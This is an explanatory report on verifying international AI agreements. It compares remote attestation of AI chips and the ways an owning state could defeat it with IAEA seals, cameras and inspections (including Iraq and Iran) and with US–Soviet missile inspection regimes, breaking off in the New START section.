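# Seals and on-site inspection as complements to remote attestation of AI chips

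## What does remote attestation prove when the chip's owner is the suspect?

Remote attestation lets someone check a computer chip from a distance. The chip sends a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded, and the recipient (the verifier) tests the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. Cloud companies already offer this on AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), so that customers can confirm what kind of machine will handle their data.

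AI governance researchers have also proposed using chips' security features to verify international agreements. Governments may one day agree on rules for AI, for instance that a powerful model must pass certain tests before wide release, and each would then want evidence that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, counts security features inside AI chips as one of six largely independent layers of such evidence. The others are devices that tap network traffic, sensors that record quantities such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. AI chips attract this attention partly because there are so few of them. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for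 Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), and a handful of companies dominate their supply.

The suspect owns the chips and keeps them in its own building, so it may be an owner-adversary, meaning a party that could tamper with its own hardware to deceive whoever checks it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because they work on sites that belong to the state they are checking. They combine remote evidence with seals, tags, cameras, visits and custody records. How much these practices could add to attestation depends on how attestation works and what it leaves unproven.

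### How a chip attests

Nertney (2023), writing for NVIDIA in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, set out the remote attestation procedure for the H100, a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA publishes few specifications, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the procedure from outside by intercepting the traffic between the company's software and the chip.

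The procedure begins in the factory, where NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. Only a holder of this identity key can produce its signatures, which anyone can verify with the matching public key. Nertney writes that NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all its copies of the secret key during manufacture, so the only one left should be in the chip. NVIDIA also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine device.

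Each time the chip starts, small security processors on it load the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and check NVIDIA's signature on each piece before running it. The chip also computes a hash of each component, called a measurement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes. The chip combines its fused secret with certain firmware measurements to derive the attestation key, the secret key that signs its attestations, so changing that firmware changes the key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

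The verifier then sends a challenge, a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. The chip must include this number in its reply, so the verifier can reject recordings of earlier replies. On the H100, the reply contains 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions, all signed with the attestation key.

To check the reply, the verifier first follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case the machine under test has supplied a false one. It asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, then confirms the signature on the reply. Finally, it fetches NVIDIA's list of approved measurements for that driver and firmware and compares them one by one with those in the reply. NVIDIA also runs an online service that does these checks. According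 to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result includes the random number, the hardware model, a device identifier and whether the chip's secure start-up was on.

A mismatch shows that the chip is not in an approved state, but it does not prove tampering. NVIDIA has warned that H100-generation GPUs with older drivers fail attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently switches off faulty memory channels, because the repair changes the measurements. An inspector who treated every failure as a violation would therefore accuse some honest owners.

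A match shows only that someone able to use a key that NVIDIA vouches for produced the reply after the challenge went out, and that the reply lists approved firmware. The verifier has to infer that the key is inside an H100 and that this H100 is the one in the declared building. Those inferences are good only if nobody with the skill to tamper with the chip has had unsupervised access to it.

### From the cloud customer to the owner-adversary

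Engineers built this procedure for a customer who rents a machine and wants to keep its data from the provider's staff or an intruder on the provider's network. They assumed a fairly strong opponent. Gu and colleagues describe one who controls the server's operating system and start-up firmware, manipulates traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and unplugs and reconnects the GPU. The design does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip itself. Nertney lists these as out of scope, and Gu and colleagues explain that they are technically difficult and have a high chance of destroying the silicon.

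For a cloud customer the exclusion is reasonable. A large provider has a business to lose, and a customer who broadly trusts it mainly needs protection from a rogue employee or a software break-in. The situation changes when the owner has to prove its own conduct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an AI developer is the attester and a regulator is the verifier, and the developer demonstrates facts about its work without revealing the model or the training data. The party that holds the hardware then has a motive to falsify the evidence, and it can work on the chips in private for as long as it likes. O'Gara and colleagues note that leading developers typically use more than 100,000 H100s to train a system, and an owner on that scale can ruin many chips while learning how to open one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International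 Agreements About AI Development*, assume that attempts to cheat would come from well-resourced states.

Such an owner also controls whether there is any evidence at all. On the H100, the owner's software for dividing a server among its users switches the confidential mode on and off. Nertney excludes denial of service, in which whoever runs the server cuts off access, as do Gu and colleagues. A customer would experience this as an outage, but a verifier has to decide whether the missing evidence is due to a breakdown or a refusal, and nothing in the protocol helps with that decision.

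A verifier who accepts the certificate also trusts NVIDIA to have made the chip as described and to have destroyed its copies of the key. A government that distrusts the manufacturer's home country may find that harder than a customer who has already chosen to run its work on NVIDIA chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of evidence from inside the chip.

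Since 2025, academic researchers have published physical attacks that recover attestation keys from commercial hardware. Intel acknowledges that two of them can reach the attestation keys of its server processors. It considers them outside the protection that its memory encryption offers, but adds that a stronger mode on newer processors helps against some. After researchers extended the work to later models, Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). On the same day in October, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer to a further attack in September 2026, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, however, AMD supplies mitigations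 for another physical attack even though it calls that attack out of scope.

The attacks in these notices target the two companies' general-purpose server processors, which run alongside the AI chips. The attacks still matter for AI chips because NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a protected environment on an Intel, AMD or Arm processor, and Gu and colleagues judge that a breach of that environment also undermines the GPU's protection.

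Intel advises verifiers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and notes that owners can use certificates they hold to identify the machines they control. If a certificate shows a cloud customer that the machine belongs to a large provider with guarded buildings, the customer has some reason to think that nobody has opened it. When the owner is the suspect, the same certificate confirms only that the suspect has the machine.

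### What a valid signature leaves open

Everything else in an attestation statement depends on the signing key still being inside the chip, because a signature from a copied key is indistinguishable from one the chip made. The random challenge does not help, because it shows only that the reply is recent. Revocation works only if somebody discovers that the key was copied and reports it, and an owner who had copied its own key would have no reason to do so. It could keep supplying statements about approved software while the chip ran something else.

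A valid signature does not prove that nobody has altered the chip or its wiring. The measurements cover firmware, settings and whatever hardware features the designers chose to include, so they would not reveal a change to anything else. Baker and colleagues describe scanning a chip's layout and checking it against the published design as an unsolved research problem. Connections between chips also matter, because training a leading model requires thousands of chips with fast links. In one NVIDIA switch system, the management controller, the programmable logic and the start-up firmware each have a separate signing key, but valid signatures from all three do not by themselves establish what else somebody has plugged in. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypted links as a way to verify how many chips work together. NVIDIA's newer systems have encrypted links among as many as eight GPUs, far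 fewer than a training cluster uses.

Remote attestation also doesn't prove where a chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. His team tested seven ways of binding the two, and in each, a client could check a legitimate server and still send its data to a different, compromised one. The protocol confirms the software's integrity but not the server's location. Scher and Thiergart discuss a remedy in which a chip answers challenges from servers in several known places. Because signals take time to travel, a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be. But the chip signs its answer, so a copied key would let the owner fake the location too.

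Attestation yields evidence only about the chips that take part, so a thousand valid replies are compatible with another thousand chips hidden in a warehouse. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate goal from checking the declared ones. Remote monitoring that does not rely on the chip has the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the cable between a data centre and the outside world, and it puts undeclared computing power outside its scope. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than look for secret buildings, partly because a developer could split a large training run among sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

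The last gap is the time after the attestation exchange. Remote attestation has traditionally covered the state of a platform, according to the survey of earlier work in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), though some researchers argue that it must also cover behaviour while programs run. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the exchange as typically a one-time event at start-up. A valid reply on Monday is therefore no evidence about Tuesday, when the owner may have restarted the chip with the confidential mode off.

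One answer is compute accounting, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) presents as a way to prove a negative. The owner supplies a verifiable receipt for every job, and the verifier checks that the jobs add up to the full capacity of the data centre. Counted in chip-hours, the unexplained remainder is

U = N × T − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

where N is the number of chips, T the hours in the period and each c the chip-hours on one receipt. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 chips for a month of 720 hours, which makes 720,000 chip-hours, and produces receipts for 650,000. The remaining 70,000 would keep 97 chips busy all month. Some of that may be honest idle time, which the owner would have to demonstrate. The sum also inherits the other gaps. If the owner has 200 further chips that it never declared, N is too low, and the verifier has missed 144,000 chip-hours however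 well the receipts add up. If the owner has copied a key, the receipts themselves may be false.

### The physical evidence

All five gaps concern objects and places, and Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas secure location reporting probably needs better-protected chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes linking the attestations of a data centre's components with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters.

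Four terms from arms control and nuclear inspection describe what such evidence would consist of. A tamper-evident seal leaves a lasting sign that access took place, but does not prevent access. A designer might also tie a seal to a chip's attestation key. A tag is a mark that identifies one item and is hard to copy or move to another. Chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, where and when. Continuity of knowledge is the inspector's justified belief that an item checked earlier has not changed since.

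| Gap | What a valid signature shows | What would have to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Copied key | Somebody used a key that the manufacturer vouches for | Evidence that nobody has opened the chip since a trusted party last held it |
| Altered chip or wiring | The measured firmware and settings match approved values | Examination of the hardware, then seals on it and its connections |
| Location | Nothing, unless the verifier also times the replies | A tag that an inspector reads on site, and continuity of knowledge afterwards |
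| Chips that never report | Nothing about chips outside the scheme | Chain of custody from the factory, and a search for undeclared sites |
| Unreported work | Approved firmware was on the chip at the time of the challenge | A record of use for the whole period, checked against power or network data |

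## How does the IAEA combine declarations, seals, cameras and inspectors?

An attestation describes a chip at one moment, and a measurement of nuclear material has the same limit. An inspector who weighs a drum of uranium in March has no direct evidence about that drum in June. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, has worked on this problem for more than half a century. Its inspectors measure the material and then leave seals and cameras behind, so that they can still rely on the result at their next visit. The agency calls this use of seals and cameras containment and surveillance.

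The IAEA gets its authority from agreements with the states it inspects. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They also accept checks (safeguards) on all their nuclear material, and each signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) describes the agency's task under these agreements as confirming that a state's declarations are correct and complete. A declaration is complete if the state has left nothing off the list, and correct if the listed material is there in the listed amounts, which is mostly what seals and cameras help confirm.

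### From the declaration to the seal

Spent fuel from a power reactor is a useful example because it often ends up in containers that are hard to reopen. The operator first records the material in each area of the plant, and the state sends the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material it holds, then reports of later changes. When a reactor discharges spent fuel, the operator notes the serial number of each assembly (a bundle of fuel rods, typically several metres long) and puts the assemblies into a deep pool of water to cool. The state then reports the change, with an estimate of the plutonium that formed in the fuel.

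Inspectors visit the plant and compare the operator's records, the state's reports and the fuel in the pool. They count the assemblies and use radiation detectors, or viewers that pick up the faint glow of spent fuel under water, to check that none is a dummy. Specialists call these measurements non-destructive assay because they leave the item intact.

Assemblies are easy to count, but powders and gases are not, so for those the agency relies on material accountancy, a balance much like that of a bank account. The material unaccounted for is

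MUF = (B + R) − (S + E)

where B is the measured stock at the beginning of the period, R the receipts, S the shipments and E the measured stock at the end. Suppose a fuel plant begins the year with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 100,000 kg, ships 98,000 kg and finds 21,970 kg at the final stocktaking. It cannot account for 30 kg. That is not proof of theft, because scales have errors and material sticks in pipes. If all the measurement errors together have a standard deviation of 20 kg, a gap of 30 kg is unremarkable. For a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% rate of false alarms, the loss would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 66 kg. Measurement errors tend to grow with the amount that a plant handles, so accountancy on its own becomes a weaker test at larger plants.

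After the fuel assemblies have spent some years in the pool, the operator may load them into heavy casks for dry storage. Inspectors watch the loading, in person or by camera, to establish which assemblies go into which cask, and then put seals across the lid. Measuring the fuel again would mean opening a cask full of intensely radioactive material. The IAEA may therefore apply two seals, or a seal and a camera, that work on different principles, so that the cask need not be reopened if one fails. In the year to June 2025 it approved such a dual system for a dry storage facility in Brazil, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

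Inspectors return regularly to collect the camera recordings and check the seals, according to training material from NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. If the seal is the one the agency applied and nobody has disturbed it, the inspector treats the earlier measurement as still valid. This maintains continuity of knowledge, which depends on how hard the seal is to copy or repair. If the seal is broken, the inspector looks for an innocent cause, such as an accident during maintenance, and reviews the recordings for the same period. If neither resolves the matter, the agency has to measure the contents again.

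### The effort a seal saves

The IAEA counts nuclear material in significant quantities, each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of the easily split isotope uranium-235. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. In 2023 the IAEA had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards at 1,367 facilities and other locations. Its safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions.

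Those staff spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, including travel and rest, which averages 39 people worldwide on any given day. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect diversion of the most dangerous material quickly, within a month for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Thirty-nine people could not remeasure everything that often, but they can check a seal in far less time than it takes to measure what is behind it, and cameras cover much of the time between visits.

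| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals verified | 23,600 | 27,900 | 25,600 | 26,000 |
| Surveillance cameras maintained | 1,530 | 1,378 | 1,414 | 1,376 |
| In-field verifications | 2,856 | 3,042 | 2,975 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 12,767 | 14,649 | 14,066 | 14,302 |
| Facilities monitored remotely | 142 | 148 | 159 | 165 |

The IAEA's workload dipped in 2020, when it had to work around the pandemic, and its inspectors still spent 2,136 days in quarantine in 2021. Since then the number of seals has stayed near 26,000, or about eight for every field verification, while remote monitoring has grown each year. In 2024 the IAEA again carried out more than 3,000 field verifications, and the head of its safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, expected the workload to keep growing as more countries turn to nuclear power.

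Random sampling cuts the work further. To find at least one missing item with probability 1 − β, an inspector has to check about

n = N × (1 − β^(1/r))

items, where N is the number of items in the store and r the number that a thief would have to take to obtain a significant quantity. If a store holds 200 fresh fuel assemblies and a bomb-maker would need five, 74 random checks give about a 90% chance of finding that at least one has gone. The method is far less useful when a single item contains enough for a weapon, because r is then 1 and the inspector has to check 180 of the 200 for the same assurance. Large casks of spent fuel fall into that category, which is another reason to seal them well.

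### Supporting measures

A seal on a door is of little use if the room has another door, so inspectors also compare the building with the plans its operator declared, a process called design information verification. The state submits a questionnaire about the plant, the agency examines the documents, and inspectors then walk through the building looking for pipes, openings or equipment that the plans do not show. They repeat these checks during the life of the plant because operators may alter it. The original rule normally required a state to submit the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, by which time concrete might already hide much of the plant. A revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, requires the state to submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

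An operator who knows the date of every inspection can also prepare for it, for instance by borrowing material from another plant to cover a shortfall. Some inspections are therefore random or at short notice, and inspectors may arrive unannounced, as Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes. A few surprise visits can replace many scheduled ones, since the operator has to behave every day as though inspectors might come.

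The IAEA deliberately checks some states and activities more than others. For each state, it identifies the ways that state could obtain material for a weapon and estimates how long each would take, counting two years or less as near term. Faster routes, and those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get more frequent and intensive checks. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied a refined version of this method to 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of annual field verifications stayed the same or fell. The agency says better randomisation and newer technology keep the checks effective, so any reduction in visits depends on the remaining ones being unpredictable.

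Cameras also need protection, because they sit for months in a building that belongs to the inspected party. Some of the 26,000 seals in the 2023 count were on the agency's own equipment. If the seal on a camera housing is intact, the inspector has some reason to believe the host did not open the camera and tamper with its recordings. The agency's newer cameras also sign their images digitally, much as a chip signs an attestation. But the agency owns the camera and seals its housing, and remote attestation of AI chips usually has neither advantage when the chips' owner is the suspect.

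Environmental sampling does not depend on the operator's records. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single microscopic particles. Enrichment and other nuclear work release such particles, which can survive for years in cracks and on ledges even after a thorough cleaning. If a plant's owner says it enriches uranium only to 5% and a cloth picks up particles enriched to 30%, the owner has to explain them. The IAEA collected 600 environmental samples in 2023. Sampling cannot measure amounts of material precisely, and a particle may have come in on imported equipment, so a positive result generally starts an investigation.

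### Iraq and the undeclared sites

No publicly known case shows a state secretly removing a large amount of declared material while comprehensive safeguards were operating. For 2023, the IAEA reported no indication of such diversion in any of the 181 states with comprehensive agreements for which it drew conclusions. This good record is weaker evidence for safeguards than it appears, because a successful secret removal would not be publicly known, and a government that wants a bomb has had the easier option of building a separate, undeclared programme.

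During the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on several ways to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them on the same site. The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, but in practice inspectors went only to agreed points at declared facilities. They discovered the scale of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, when the United Nations Security Council gave them far wider access. In June of that year, a team working from intelligence photographs caught up with a convoy carrying enrichment equipment, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

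The declared fuel was also vulnerable to diversion. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq prepared to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel for a single weapon. War interrupted the work. Seals and accounts would eventually have exposed the diversion, but inspectors came only every six months or so, and Iraq might have finished extracting the uranium before they found out.

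The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors also gain complementary access, the right to visit and take samples at places beyond the declared plants, normally with 24 hours' notice. The notice can be as short as two hours for a building on a declared site that they are already inspecting.

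For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA concludes at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the protocol is also in force, the agency may conclude after a full evaluation that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. In 2024 it drew this broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements, and it was still evaluating the absence of undeclared material in another 61. Even when a government cooperates, building confidence that nothing is hidden takes years longer than building confidence in the declared stock.

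### Intelligence tips

Access rights are of limited use to inspectors who do not know where to look, and governments' intelligence services have often told them. The IAEA says it evaluates information from third parties along with open sources, the state's own reports and its inspectors' findings. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed what they knew about an enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain at Fordow, days after Iran had admitted to the agency that it had a second plant. An Iranian exile group, rather than a government, had publicly exposed the first plant, at Natanz, in 2002.

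In Syria, the IAEA learned of a suspected reactor too late for a normal inspection. Israel bombed the building, at Dair Alzour, in 2007, and the United States briefed the agency on its intelligence about the site the following year. The IAEA judged it very likely that the building was a reactor that Syria should have declared, and in August 2023 its director general reported that no new information had changed that assessment. Seals and cameras could not have helped, because Syria had never told the agency about the site.

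Tips can also be false, so inspectors need evidence of their own. In March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion of Iraq, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran and shared material from it with the agency. The IAEA pressed for access to places that Iran had not declared, and in August 2020 Iran agreed to open two of them. Crisis Group, an organisation that analyses conflicts, recorded that inspectors took environmental samples at one within weeks and planned to visit the other that month. The IAEA's board later formally found that Iran had broken its agreement because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security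 Council*.

If the IAEA uses intelligence, the host country may come to regard its inspectors as spies. In November 2026, after the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran complained that the offer could draw inspectors into secret intelligence gathering. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, wrote to assure Iran that his inspectors would protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

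### How the agency lost track of Iran's material

Iran has interrupted IAEA monitoring several times, usually openly. In January 2006 it removed the agency's seals from enrichment equipment at Natanz while inspectors were present, and the following month it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. Seals can't stop a state from reopening equipment, but they do keep it from doing so secretly. Other governments learned of Iran's removal of the seals at once.

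Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran provisionally resumed applying the protocol and accepted monitoring beyond it, including cameras in the workshops where it made centrifuge parts. The United States left the agreement in 2018. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1, and it ended the inspectors' access to the workshops. The cameras kept running for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 it removed 27 cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under the agreement. As a result, the IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran was making, and Iran could in principle have sent unrecorded machines to an undeclared plant.

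Although the loss of the workshop cameras damaged part of the IAEA's evidence, its knowledge of Iran's declared uranium remained largely intact. Inspectors continued to visit the declared enrichment plants and verify the stock, even after Iran barred several of the most experienced in 2023. For that year, the IAEA could still conclude that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful activities. It could not rule out undeclared material, because Iran had stopped applying the protocol and had not resolved the questions about its undeclared sites.

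On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's 35-state board found Iran in non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day, before the visit could take place, and the United States joined in on the 22nd. The agency suspended its near-daily inspections in Iran when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors.

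Inspectors regained only partial access. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on steps to restart inspections, and by 19 November the IAEA had checked many of the plants that the attacks had not hit (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the next day, after the board passed a further resolution. Inspections stopped a second time when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

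The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, covers the 22 facilities Iran had declared. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station during the reporting period, and its three units count as three facilities. They had no access to any facility in the following period, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Inspectors returned to Bushehr that month but had visited no other site by mid-November, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

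### What the IAEA could still conclude

The agency's last estimate, which is still a starting point, is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons use uranium enriched to roughly 90%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from information Iran provided and the plants' past operating records. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten significant quantities if Iran enriched it further.

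The agency cannot say where that uranium is now or how much of it survived the strikes. Commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. They also showed activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the IAEA could not establish its nature or purpose without going there, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The agency has said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium remains at one site, but it has not verified this. It does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is, so it cannot verify the plant's status or Iran's claim that the attacks damaged it.

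By November 2026 Grossi reported that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about Iran's highly enriched uranium for more than a year. It could not conclude that Iran had diverted none of its declared material, though this is not a finding that Iran diverted any. The conclusion the agency could draw for 2023 depended on inspectors being able to return. Once they could not, the old measurements could no longer support a conclusion about the present.

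The agency could recover some of the lost knowledge. It wants Iran to submit a special report on its enriched uranium and new design information for the damaged plants (IAEA, 2026). Inspectors could then weigh and sample whatever is there. If the total matched the June 2025 estimate, allowing for measurement error, the agency would have regained most of what it knew about the stock. A shortfall would be much harder to interpret, because the missing uranium could be under rubble, dispersed by the bombing or hidden somewhere else. Inspectors could also count the surviving centrifuges, but they would have no total to compare with the count because there has been no reliable production record since 2021. Past computation would be even harder to verify because it leaves no material to weigh.

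## How did Washington and Moscow inspect each other's missiles?

Most countries that the IAEA inspects have promised not to build nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands. In 1972 they began agreeing to limits on the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. Each wanted proof that the other was complying, without letting the other's officers learn how its own weapons worked. They eventually settled on short, escorted visits with the secret parts of the weapons covered.

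Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the last of these treaties, New START, in 2010. It capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether in use or not. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or truck that fires a missile, and a missile counts as deployed when it is in one. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry. Warheads in storage and short-range nuclear weapons did not count.

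### From satellites to site visits

Washington and Moscow each used satellites and other remote intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means, to check the other's compliance with the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Satellites can photograph silos and the launch tubes on submarines in harbour, but they can't show missiles in sheds or how many warheads are under a nose cone. The negotiators therefore limited launchers, which could be counted from the photographs.

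Starting with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, treaties also required the two sides to exchange data, notify each other of changes and accept inspections to check the data, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes. The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by mid-1991 while each other's inspectors watched. A total ban is easier to check than a cap, because a single missile found anywhere is a violation.

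| Treaty | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other remote intelligence |
| INF, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range, all banned | Satellites, data exchange, site visits, resident monitors at a factory gate |
| START I, 1991 | Launchers, bombers and a fixed number of warheads for each type of missile | The same methods, plus inspections of the warheads on individual missiles |
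| New START, 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers, launchers, and the warheads actually on each missile | Satellites, a shared database, an identifier on every missile and bomber, up to 18 visits a year |

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019. Even if the inspections had continued, inspectors could have visited only declared sites, the same limit the IAEA faced in Iraq.

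### Monitors at the factory gate

Under the INF Treaty, occasional visits could not show whether the Soviet factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 km east of Moscow, was still making banned missiles. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal missile with a longer range. Their first stages looked much alike, so a banned missile could have left the plant in the container of a legal one. From 1988 the United States therefore kept up to 30 monitors at Votkinsk around the clock. Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

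Any vehicle leaving the factory that was big enough to carry a missile had to use a gate where monitors could check and measure its load. At Votkinsk, they could X-ray part of a missile inside its canister, which was enough to tell one type from the other, and a few times a year they could have a canister opened. They could also watch the fence. They could not enter the factory, so they learned how many missiles left but not how workers built them or how many were in stock.

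One of the treaty's sharpest disputes was over how to operate the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. In March 1990 Soviet officials sent missiles out without letting the American monitors scan them. The monitors had no power to stop the shipment, but they saw it leave, and the two governments then negotiated a procedure.

START I kept monitors at Votkinsk, now to count mobile missiles as they left the factory, because satellites struggle to find missiles that move around on trucks. The monitors could read an identifier on each missile or its canister, under the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*, and an escort had to show them that the vehicle held the declared number and type. The host could also examine the equipment that monitors shipped in.

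By the 2000s Russia was still building mobile missiles while the United States had none, so the American monitors at Votkinsk saw far more than their counterparts in Utah. The Americans left when START I expired in December 2009, and New START has no resident monitors. A country must instead give at least 48 hours' notice before any solid-fuel missile leaves a factory. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, the notice gives the other side time to watch the departure by satellite. A monitor at the gate would also have seen an unannounced missile. Under New START, detecting one depends on a satellite passing at the right moment or an inspector finding the missile later.

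### Declarations and identifiers

Under New START, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and bases, with diagrams of the sites that inspectors could visit. Each side sent a full update every six months and had to report within five days if a missile moved to another base or a new silo opened. Changes in warhead numbers could wait for the next update.

Every missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier that its owner could never change. According to the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner chose the identifier's size and applied it using its own technology. A missile in a canister had the same identifier on its first stage and on the canister, and once the missile was deployed, the identifier also appeared on or near the launcher. Inspectors could compare the identifier they read on site with the entry in the database.

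These identifiers were weaker than true tags because the missiles' owner made them and could have put the same one on two missiles. They worked only in combination with the other measures. If inspectors found a missile in a storage shed with an identifier that the database listed for a silo 2,000 km away, the owner would have had to explain the mismatch. AI chip identifiers raise the same question of who applies them and who could copy them.

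### Choosing a base

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The *New START ABA* analysis lists eight of these as Type Two, which leaves ten for Type One. Type One inspections took place at working missile, submarine and air bases and covered both deployed and non-deployed weapons. Type Two inspections took place at sites such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and former bases, where inspectors checked non-deployed missiles or confirmed that the owner had destroyed or converted a weapon. Each side could run only one inspection at a time in the other's territory.

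Inspectors gave at least 32 hours' notice of their arrival, without naming the site. If Americans gave notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, they could land at one of two agreed airports in Russia from 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They had to name the base within four hours of landing, so by 9 p.m. if they landed at 5 p.m. The base then had one hour to stop moving missiles, launchers, bombers and any closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hide one. Its crews also had to stop loading or unloading warheads and could not open closed silo doors. Russia had until 9 p.m. on Wednesday to bring the team to the base.

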